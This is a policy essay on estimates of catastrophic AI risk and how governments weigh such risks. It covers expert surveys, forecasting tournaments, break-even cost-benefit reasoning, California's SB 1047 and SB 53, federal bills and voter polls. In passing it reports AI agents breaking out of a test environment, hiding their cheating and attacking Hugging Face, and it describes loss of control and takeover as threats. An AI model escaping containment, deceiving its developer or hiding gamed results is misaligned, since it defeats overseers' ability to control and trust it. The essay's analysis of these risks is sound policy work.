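*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. It covered 24 kinds of risk, but experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely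 they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would take no additional measures against AI risks and once assuming that they would take sensible, affordable ones.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new measures were taken. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, the category closest to loss of control, got about 17%. With new measures, the estimate for that category fell to 9%, and the two highest fell to 12%.

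A "catastrophe" in this study could be much smaller than the breakdown of a society. The definition included events that caused more than a million deaths, but also events that caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, as Hurricane Katrina did. An expert who expected an expensive cyberattack could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected mass death. It would also be wrong to combine the figures, because the risks overlap and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the total. If the risks were independent, eighteen of them at 10% each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely.

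The sample may also have overrepresented worried people. Some experts nominated themselves, and only 20% of those whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and the experts' lack of a forecasting record. The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, and an average hides that disagreement.

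### A tournament that changed few minds

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on existential risks for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate on questions about the next year or two. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups were meant to debate until they converged, with money for good answers. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, although they could win prizes for persuading one another.

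| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 (at least a tenth of humanity dies) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at roughly 3%, and the superforecasters put it at about an eighth of that. Saeri and colleagues attribute the 3% figure to the tournament's forecasters generally, but it came from the AI experts.

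Some of the gap may reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats preventing human extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left nobody to defend many of the arguments. Participants also recalled that they communicated through comment threads and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply.

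General outlook probably mattered too. Specialist knowledge of AI cannot easily explain why people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. In a later project, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics study the subject together for about eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The two groups agreed about much of the near future, but disagreed more about how quickly the world can change and which side had the burden of proof.

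Accuracy in the tournament had no clear relationship with people's estimates of long-term risk, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* discusses the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress and been too optimistic about green technology. On four tests of AI ability, including the mathematics gold medal, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

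The results therefore give reason to distrust the superforecasters' low expectations of AI progress, but they don't directly show that the 0.38% estimate is too low. Someone could expect AI to improve quickly and still think people will keep control of it. All the estimates also predate ChatGPT's release.

### Are the numbers good enough to use?

In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, or by using a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither method is available for extinction from AI, so the estimates are personal judgements expressed as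 numbers.

They also argue that nobody can tell whose judgement is good. For example, 100 possible disasters might each have a true chance of 0.01%. One forecaster puts each at 1%, and another puts each at 0.01%. Most likely none of the disasters happens, and the first forecaster looks only slightly worse than the second despite being wrong by a factor of 100. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, since extinction could happen only once.

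People appear to struggle with very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave estimates of the probability of extinction that were about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in 1,000, instead of percentages. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but the institute did not test this.

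People also drop the caveats from numbers as they repeat them. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction to decide how much weight to give future generations. According to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), a research group described this assumption as an estimate and compared it with the risk of dying on the road, and *The Atlantic* then told readers that human extinction was over five times likelier than a car crash to kill a typical person. The group and the magazine both later issued corrections.

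One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that officials can't avoid making a judgement. A government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were too small to matter, and it's easier to argue with a stated number than an unstated one. The blogger Scott Alexander also points out that good forecasters do well on elections and wars, even though each is unique in some way. But these events are fairly common as a group, and forecasters soon learn whether they were right, so success with them is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

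A rough number can still be useful when even the lowest serious estimate is high. An upper limit of 1.5 in 100,000 a year on the risk of natural extinction comes to about 0.12% between 2022 and 2100. The superforecasters, the more sceptical group, put the risk from AI alone at 0.38%, about three times as high. If they were even roughly right, AI deserves more attention than asteroids and supervolcanoes. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that 0.38% may be far too high, and nobody can prove them wrong. But their argument applies equally to anyone who is confident that the risk is negligible. The estimates seem good enough to justify investigating the risk, but far too uncertain to determine exactly how much a country should give up to reduce it.

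### National risk registers

Many governments rank possible disasters to decide what to prepare for. Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a secret assessment. Departments propose risks and write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, a severe version that could plausibly happen. Experts then challenge these scenarios. The register's 2023 edition covered 89 risks, including a pandemic and an attack on the power grid.

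Officials score each scenario from one to five for impact and for likelihood. They judge likelihood over the next two years for deliberate attacks and the next five for most accidents and natural disasters. The lowest likelihood score means a chance below 0.2%, and the highest means more than 25%. The highest impact score for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score as one that killed everyone. The scale works well enough for deciding how many ambulances a country needs, but it can't show that one hazard is a million times worse than another.

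The 2023 register treated AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that gradually makes other dangers worse. It mentioned disinformation and the danger of becoming less competitive if the country handled AI badly. Chronic risks had no worst-case scenario and no place on the chart of likelihood and impact. In 2025 the government moved them to a separate document, which still included AI. The chronic label made sense for AI's influence on fraud or unemployment, but it fits a sudden loss of control much less well, because that would be an event that needs an emergency plan, like a pandemic.

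American officials have a similar gap. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's National Risk Index, which compares places within the country, covers 18 natural hazards and relies heavily on how often each has struck. It has no obvious way to include a hazard that has never occurred. RAND's assessment of six catastrophic hazards included AI, but only because a 2022 law required the government to examine such risks.

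To put AI on the British chart, officials would have to choose between very different estimates. The Delphi panel's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would get the second-highest likelihood score. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, which would get one of the two lowest scores. Much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe, since the tournaments counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people or more. Officials would therefore have to specify which disaster they meant before scoring it.

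## How much evidence is required before acting

After estimating a risk, an official still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on, and that often depends on who has the burden of proof. In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, even if the drug has harmed nobody. For industrial chemicals, the burden for decades fell mostly on the government. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a court threw out most of the ban two years later, largely because the agency had not properly considered milder measures. Asbestos stayed on sale even though it had killed thousands of people.

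The same assessment can stop one product and have no effect on another, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a testing group reports that it can't rule out that a new AI model would escape its developer's control. The report is a serious obstacle to release if the developer has to prove that the model is safe, but it's not nearly enough to block it if the government has to prove that the model is dangerous.

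### Wait, weigh or take precautions

The simplest rule is to act only after a hazard has hurt someone. Officials who follow it seldom waste money on imaginary dangers, and they know what they are trying to fix. The rule works well when the first accidents are small, but it fails if the first one is so severe that nobody gets to learn from it, as Wiener pointed out about rare catastrophes.

Cost-benefit analysis allows officials to act earlier. They multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, estimate how much of that expected harm a policy would prevent, and compare this reduction with the policy's cost.

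Under a precautionary rule, officials guard against the worst plausible outcome even if nobody can agree how likely it is. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the strictest version, called maximin, officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Critics of precaution tend to attack the strict version, while its supporters defend the mild one.

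### A billion dollars against a million deaths

Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and aims to prevent a disaster that would kill a million people. To compare the cost with the lives at stake, analysts need a dollar value for preventing a death. American agencies estimate this from how people trade money against small risks, such as the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, which is close to the figure US agencies now use.

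At $13 million each, a million deaths come to $13 trillion. The programme breaks even if it cuts the probability of the disaster by

$1 billion / $13 trillion = 1/13,000

or about 0.008 percentage points. This is the reduction the programme has to achieve, which is different from the size of the risk. If the chance of the disaster is one in 1,000, the programme has to remove about a thirteenth of it. If the chance is one in 100,000, the programme isn't worth the money even if it removes the risk completely.

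People who disagree about the probability can still use this result, because they only have to agree on whether the reduction is above or below one in 13,000. Circular A-4, the White House's guide to analysing new regulations, recommends break-even calculations for benefits that agencies can't quantify. The Department of Homeland Security has used them for rules against terrorism.

The method gives no clear answer when the estimates fall on both sides of the line. Say that sceptics think the programme would cut the risk by one in a million, which makes it worth $13 million, and worried experts think it would cut the risk by one in 1,000, which makes it worth $13 billion. An official who waits for demonstrated harm would reject the programme because nobody has died. One who guards against the worst case would pay for it. An official who weighs costs and benefits has to decide how much to trust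 each group, and surprisingly little trust in the worried experts is enough. If they have only an 8% chance of being right, the expected reduction is

0.08 × 1/1,000 + 0.92 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/12,400

and the programme just passes. The higher estimate dominates because it is a thousand times larger. This is sound reasoning if the official really believes the 8%, but it gives anyone who wants the money a reason to exaggerate.

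Expensive policies must meet a much higher standard. A pause in AI development that cost $1 trillion would have to cut the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by one in 13. If the disaster would kill all 340 million Americans, a cut of about one in 4,400 would be enough. The argument about a pause therefore depends as much on how bad people think the disaster would be as on how likely they think it is.

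### The case for spending more

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of one at at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. They list measures the US government could fund, such as better protective equipment, monitoring sewage for new pathogens, and AI safety research, and expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

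Shulman and Thornley assume that these measures would cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, this would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At a cautious $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Government analysts also value future benefits less than present ones. At 7% a year, the highest of the usual discount rates, the total falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

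Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. Some philosophers think extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. A government that accepted this view would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and they think voters would not tolerate this. Their calculation doesn't depend on the view, since about 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people who are already alive.

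The weak point is the assumption that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which the paper defends mainly by calling it "a low bar". Under the paper's cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. This is a thirtieth of the estimated risk, which seems achievable. If the true risk were ten times smaller, though, the programme would have to remove a third of it to break even.

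Another argument for preventing pandemics doesn't rely on forecasting anything unprecedented. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so officials have a rough idea of how often to expect them. No such record exists for AI catastrophes. AI also accounts for at most $10 billion of the spending on the list, so the calculation supports paying for safety research but is little help in judging expensive limits on AI development.

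### An attempt to change the rulebook

Circular A-4 tells agencies how to weigh costs and benefits but gives little guidance on disasters that have never happened. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposes amending it so that agencies would quantify the costs and benefits of policies on catastrophic risks, as they do for other policies, and would also have to explain in words why the policy made sense. The paper also proposes a separate executive order requiring agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field.

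Phillips-Robins considered the precautionary principle and rejected it. An official who followed maximin would choose the option with the least bad worst case. That official would have to ban a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but had a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed, because in the worst case millions of people would take it and suffer. For other decisions the rule gives no answer, because either choice could lead to catastrophe. For example, research on new viruses might help stop the next pandemic or might start it.

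Defenders of precaution reply that for some events no meaningful probability exists. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think we can talk about catastrophic pandemics or "our subjection to robots" only by telling stories. Phillips-Robins, like Narayanan and Kapoor's critics, answers that doing nothing also assumes a probability. Even so, officials don't need a single number to decide. An official who can't tell whether a risk is one in 1,000 or one in a million can still look for cheap measures that make sense either way.

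The amendment would not have let agencies rely on numbers alone, either. Climate scientists estimated a 90% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by two to five degrees, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five. If the probabilities fall quickly above five degrees, there is little chance of more than six. If they fall slowly, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%. Nobody knows how quickly they fall, but the expected damage depends heavily on it. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that under some assumptions the expected cost becomes infinite, which would mean society should give up nearly everything to avoid the risk.

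Phillips-Robins suggests treating larger estimates of a policy's benefits with more suspicion, because a claim that one policy will save billions of lives is often mistaken. This is useful protection against exaggeration, but it could also lead officials to dismiss a real threat of extinction just because the numbers are so big.

The White House rewrote Circular A-4 in November 2023, but the Trump administration withdrew the new version early in 2025 and restored the 2003 one. The general duty to weigh costs and benefits remains in force. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, describes two researchers arguing in November that tax rules should be exempt from this duty. The circular applies only to regulations written by agencies, so Congress can pass a law on AI without a cost-benefit analysis.

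### The one percent doctrine

In late 2001, American officials heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Vice President Cheney said that the government had to treat even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear bomb "as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind argues that this thinking came to guide much of the government's response to terrorism, including the invasion of Iraq.

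There were good reasons to suspect Iraq of hiding banned weapons. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and before the 1991 Gulf War American analysts had underestimated its nuclear programme. After 1998 it kept weapons inspectors out for four years. When it let them back in, they carried out more than 700 inspections without finding any stockpiles. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles years earlier. The war killed almost 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

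The doctrine of treating a 1% chance of an attack as a certainty overstates the benefit of acting by a factor of 100. If an attack would have killed a million people, and each life is valued at $13 million, removing a 1% chance of it was worth about $130 billion. That would have paid for many years of inspections, but the Iraq War cost the US government over $1 trillion, not counting the deaths.

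The doctrine also leaves almost no role for evidence. Hundreds of inspections that find nothing might reasonably lower an official's estimate from 50% to 20%, but nobody can search a country thoroughly enough to bring it below 1%. In effect, Iraq had to prove that it had no weapons of mass destruction, to a standard that no country could have met.

Still, the Iraq war was only partly a case of acting on slight evidence. In public, Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and much of the evidence was secret, so few outsiders could check it. An official who admitted that the chance was only 1% might not have won support for a war.

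Some of this applies to new technologies. AI companies also hold evidence that outsiders can't check, and a frightening event can help people advance a plan they already had. But Iraq either had the weapons in 2003 or it didn't, and inspectors could look for them. The danger from future AI depends on systems that nobody has built yet, so inspecting today's models can't settle the question. Waiting was also safer with Iraq, which would have struggled to build a large arsenal in a few months with inspectors present, while AI can improve a great deal in that time.

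The biggest difference between the Iraq and AI cases is the response. An invasion is certain to kill people, and nobody can undo it. Most proposals on AI, such as testing models before release, are more like the weapons inspections in Iraq than the invasion. If a testing rule turns out to be unnecessary, it will have cost money and delayed useful products, but Congress can repeal it. A worldwide ban on advanced AI that governments enforced with military threats would be much more like the invasion. So would a reckless race to build AI on the grounds that China has a 1% chance of dominating the world.

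### California and the evidence dilemma

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could help cause disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to keep the ability to shut the model down, and to withhold it if the risk was unreasonable.

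Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, but he would not accept a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The word "trajectory" suggests that he would have accepted evidence about where AI was heading, but he didn't say what finding would be enough. Russell Alexander had asked the swine flu officials much the same question in 1976, and they didn't answer it.

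Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of the subject, which was published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk, for example because AI's abilities have suddenly jumped. Bengio's group found clear evidence of harm from scams, biased systems and fake sexual images, but the evidence on AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but still unclear.

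Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes more than observed harm. Governments can also learn from simulations, past cases, and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. They write that "we do not need to observe a nuclear weapon explode" to predict that it would do extensive harm.

That example shows that people can foresee some harms before they happen, but AI is harder to predict than a nuclear bomb was. Physicists had a well-tested theory of what a bomb would do, and they still detonated one in the desert before using the weapon in war. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature.

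Bommasani and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that governments can do something about the lack of evidence. Oil companies' internal documents described the risks of climate change, which shows that an industry can know a lot that the public doesn't. They therefore recommend that AI companies disclose more about safety, that independent researchers test models, and that governments protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. These measures are fairly cheap and would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. They ease the evidence dilemma, but a government that has gathered alarming evidence must still decide when to stop a company.

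In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its AI models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. Nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, so Anthropic was in effect applying a precautionary rule to itself.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law follows the recommendations of Newsom's experts, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report the most critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require a company to hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

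SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. Otherwise, a model's misbehaviour generally counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company might therefore not have to report an AI agent that escaped but hurt nobody, although such cases are some of the best evidence officials could get before a disaster.

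### Should governments act only on harms they can see?

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that governments should focus on observable harms, such as lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He classes superintelligence that turns against people, and AI that keeps improving itself, as speculative. The mathematician I. J. Good described this kind of self-improvement as an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and El Louadi points out that nobody had observed one in the 60 years since. In his view, officials can't design rules for something that doesn't exist. He also thinks that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and lets big companies pose as the only ones able to keep AI safe.

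A law against a danger that nobody has seen is hard to design. It has to define the danger, and a poor definition could miss it while burdening harmless products. Governor Gavin Newsom had a similar worry about SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Observed harm also gives courts something definite to judge, which makes it harder for officials to ban things simply because they dislike them.

But 60 years without an intelligence explosion is weak evidence, because for nearly all of that time no computer was remotely capable of one. El Louadi was writing in November 2025, and part of his argument is now out of date. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research that improves it, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and tried to hide their cheating. There has still been no runaway improvement or lethal takeover. Hoes and Gilardi found no sign of the distraction in their experiments.

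El Louadi's line between observable and speculative harms is also less clear than it looks. He lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" under the current impact of job losses, but this is a forecast, since most people in those jobs still have them. If a forecast is a good enough reason to act on unemployment, then someone who opposes acting on catastrophe can't object only that the evidence is a forecast. They would have to show that the forecasts of catastrophe are worse, which they may well be.

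### Three bills in Congress

Federal lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. One supporter, the Republican Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill required the biggest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents.

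*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but would place the burden of proof differently. The first is the FRONTIER Act, as revised by Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its original Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version. The second is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, introduced on 3 December. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy.

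| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the developer must show | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Enough to win approval before release | That the model meets the government's safety standards |
| How the government could stop a release | By finding the model dangerous | By refusing approval | By finding the model unacceptably dangerous |

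The MONITOR Act would treat an advanced AI model much like a new drug. The developer would need approval first, so any serious doubt would count against it. In September, Schiff explained the urgency in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), calling the rogue agents "harbingers" and saying that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. The FRONTIER Act would leave more of the burden on the government. Without a binding standard to cite, officials who wanted to block a model would have to argue that it was dangerous, perhaps in court, using whatever the independent testers had found.

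The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in a model's life, with evaluators testing models before a company used them even internally. This matters because the Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI's own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could also limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This power is the most precautionary part of the three bills because the government could slow development before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous.

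*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would arguably make it even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt to a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. If those measures include the government evaluators, the secretary would have little independent evidence until then for deciding when to order a halt.

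## From believing in a risk to making it a priority

An AI bill can pass only if enough legislators put it ahead of other business, and even legislators who accept that the danger is real may not give it that priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June. Of those polled, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

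Few voters were in both groups. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two priorities. By subtraction, only about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The comparison is rough because the figures are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter ranked AI highly.

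The headline's "don't care" goes too far. Voters could make only two choices, and someone with high rent and a sick parent could easily use both on those problems. Some may expect extinction only in a distant century, and the numbing that dulls people's reactions to huge death tolls may also contribute. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court overturned it. If he is right, a poll taken in a quiet month is a poor guide to how voters would react to a disaster.

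### Agreement costs nothing

Pollsters can get far higher figures than 27% by asking people whether they agree with a statement. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 84% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. That statement combines two claims, and people could agree with it without giving anything up.

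In the same poll, support for a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards.

Voters who are very worried about AI may still have little reason to base their vote on it if they see no difference between the parties on the issue. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% of 1,330 adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Respondents also judged whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than President Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24%.

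The warnings of September 2026 may have changed this. Bernie Sanders said that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country" in the midterm elections, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But Sanders was campaigning for a pause at the time. Newsweek also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but this again measures agreement rather than priority. Nobody seems to have published a poll since September in which voters ranked AI against other issues, so the 6% may be out of date.

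### What security professionals believe

People who manage threats for a living might be more likely to prioritize the risks they believe in. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They invited 350 people, found through professional contacts and respondents' suggestions, and offered $150 for completing the survey. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years.

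This method was a practical way to reach senior officials, but it probably overrepresents people who already take AI seriously. The funder, the Future of Life Institute, has itself called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, so the answers don't reflect any reaction to the year's most famous AI incident.

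Respondents ranked the three greatest threats from AI to national security. Misuse by adversaries made the top three for 72% of them and automated disinformation for 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually handing over decisions to AI each made it for 39%. Yet when Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%.

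Respondents gave loss of control a one-in-three chance but worried more about disinformation. This may be partly because "outside human control" covers anything from an agent that runs uncontrolled for a weekend to a permanent takeover. Many respondents apparently had something milder than a takeover in mind, since only 26% gave a probability of 10% or more to an AI catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050, and most put the risk of extinction below 1%.

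Respondents also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 15% to 75%. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But the median answer was 33%, so at least half of them gave it less than an even chance.

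In the survey, 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. They first estimated the risk, then said how much of it society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35% would accept less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to say.

Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. I calculated from the percentages that about 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine in the same range and 22 in a lower one. The 61% combines the first two groups, although some of the nine may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit. That is about 34 people, or 31% of the whole sample, so the claim in the survey's foreword that a majority of respondents hold this view is wrong.

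Some two dozen experienced people thought their country was running a greater risk of mass death than it should, while official policy was moving the other way. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Respondents mostly blamed institutions for the country's weak defences, and 59% named slow responses as one of the most significant gaps. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another complained that leaders worried so much about risk that they held back innovation.

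### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Policymakers' sense of urgency can also grow while their beliefs about particular harms change little. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and another 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

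Over the same year, the officials' expectations about specific effects, such as more surveillance or fewer jobs, did not change significantly. But the share who expected AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Perhaps ChatGPT made the same harms seem closer, or perhaps officials were following national politicians who had started to talk about regulation. Hatz and colleagues surveyed different people each year and did not ask about extinction, so the result is only suggestive.

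Some 57% of these officials thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to make any. The survey also tested whether thinking about the distant future would change their views. A random half read that some children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100. Reading this had no clear effect on whether they expected AI to do good or harm.

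### The view from inside

Surveys can show that officials believe in a risk but fail to act on it, while interviews are better for finding out why. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) is based on interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for companies or campaign groups.

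Several policymakers expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, months before COVID-19 spread around the world, a senior government adviser predicted that an event would make the case for pandemic preparation obvious. "But of course, after that, it's too late," the adviser said.

Money was one obstacle. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggled to get steady funding because politicians treated each emergency as a freak event. Another interviewee said that when a health ministry requests money for "preparedness", the treasury asks what the word means and what return it will get, and there is no standard answer.

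Lack of time also kept policymakers from prioritizing risks they believed in. One interviewee compared legislators to "single parents with three jobs", who can think only about the next thing. Some interviewees also feared sounding extreme. One hoped to be able to tell a general about working on existential risk without looking like a "doomsday prepper". Another avoided the phrase "global catastrophic risk" because it scared senior leaders, and preferred the duller "tail end risk mitigation".

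Many interviewees still thought that individuals could change policy. One said they had persuaded an aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, which secured significant money for research on the ethics of new technology. The member neither understood the subject nor cared about it. Interviewees thought individuals had the most influence early on, before parties had taken sides.

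The story is encouraging, but few people would oppose a small research budget, whereas a pause in AI development would have powerful opponents. People who try to influence policy for a living also have a reason to believe that their efforts work. Nathan and Hyams found their 16 interviewees partly through existing contacts and do not claim that the group represents policymakers in general.

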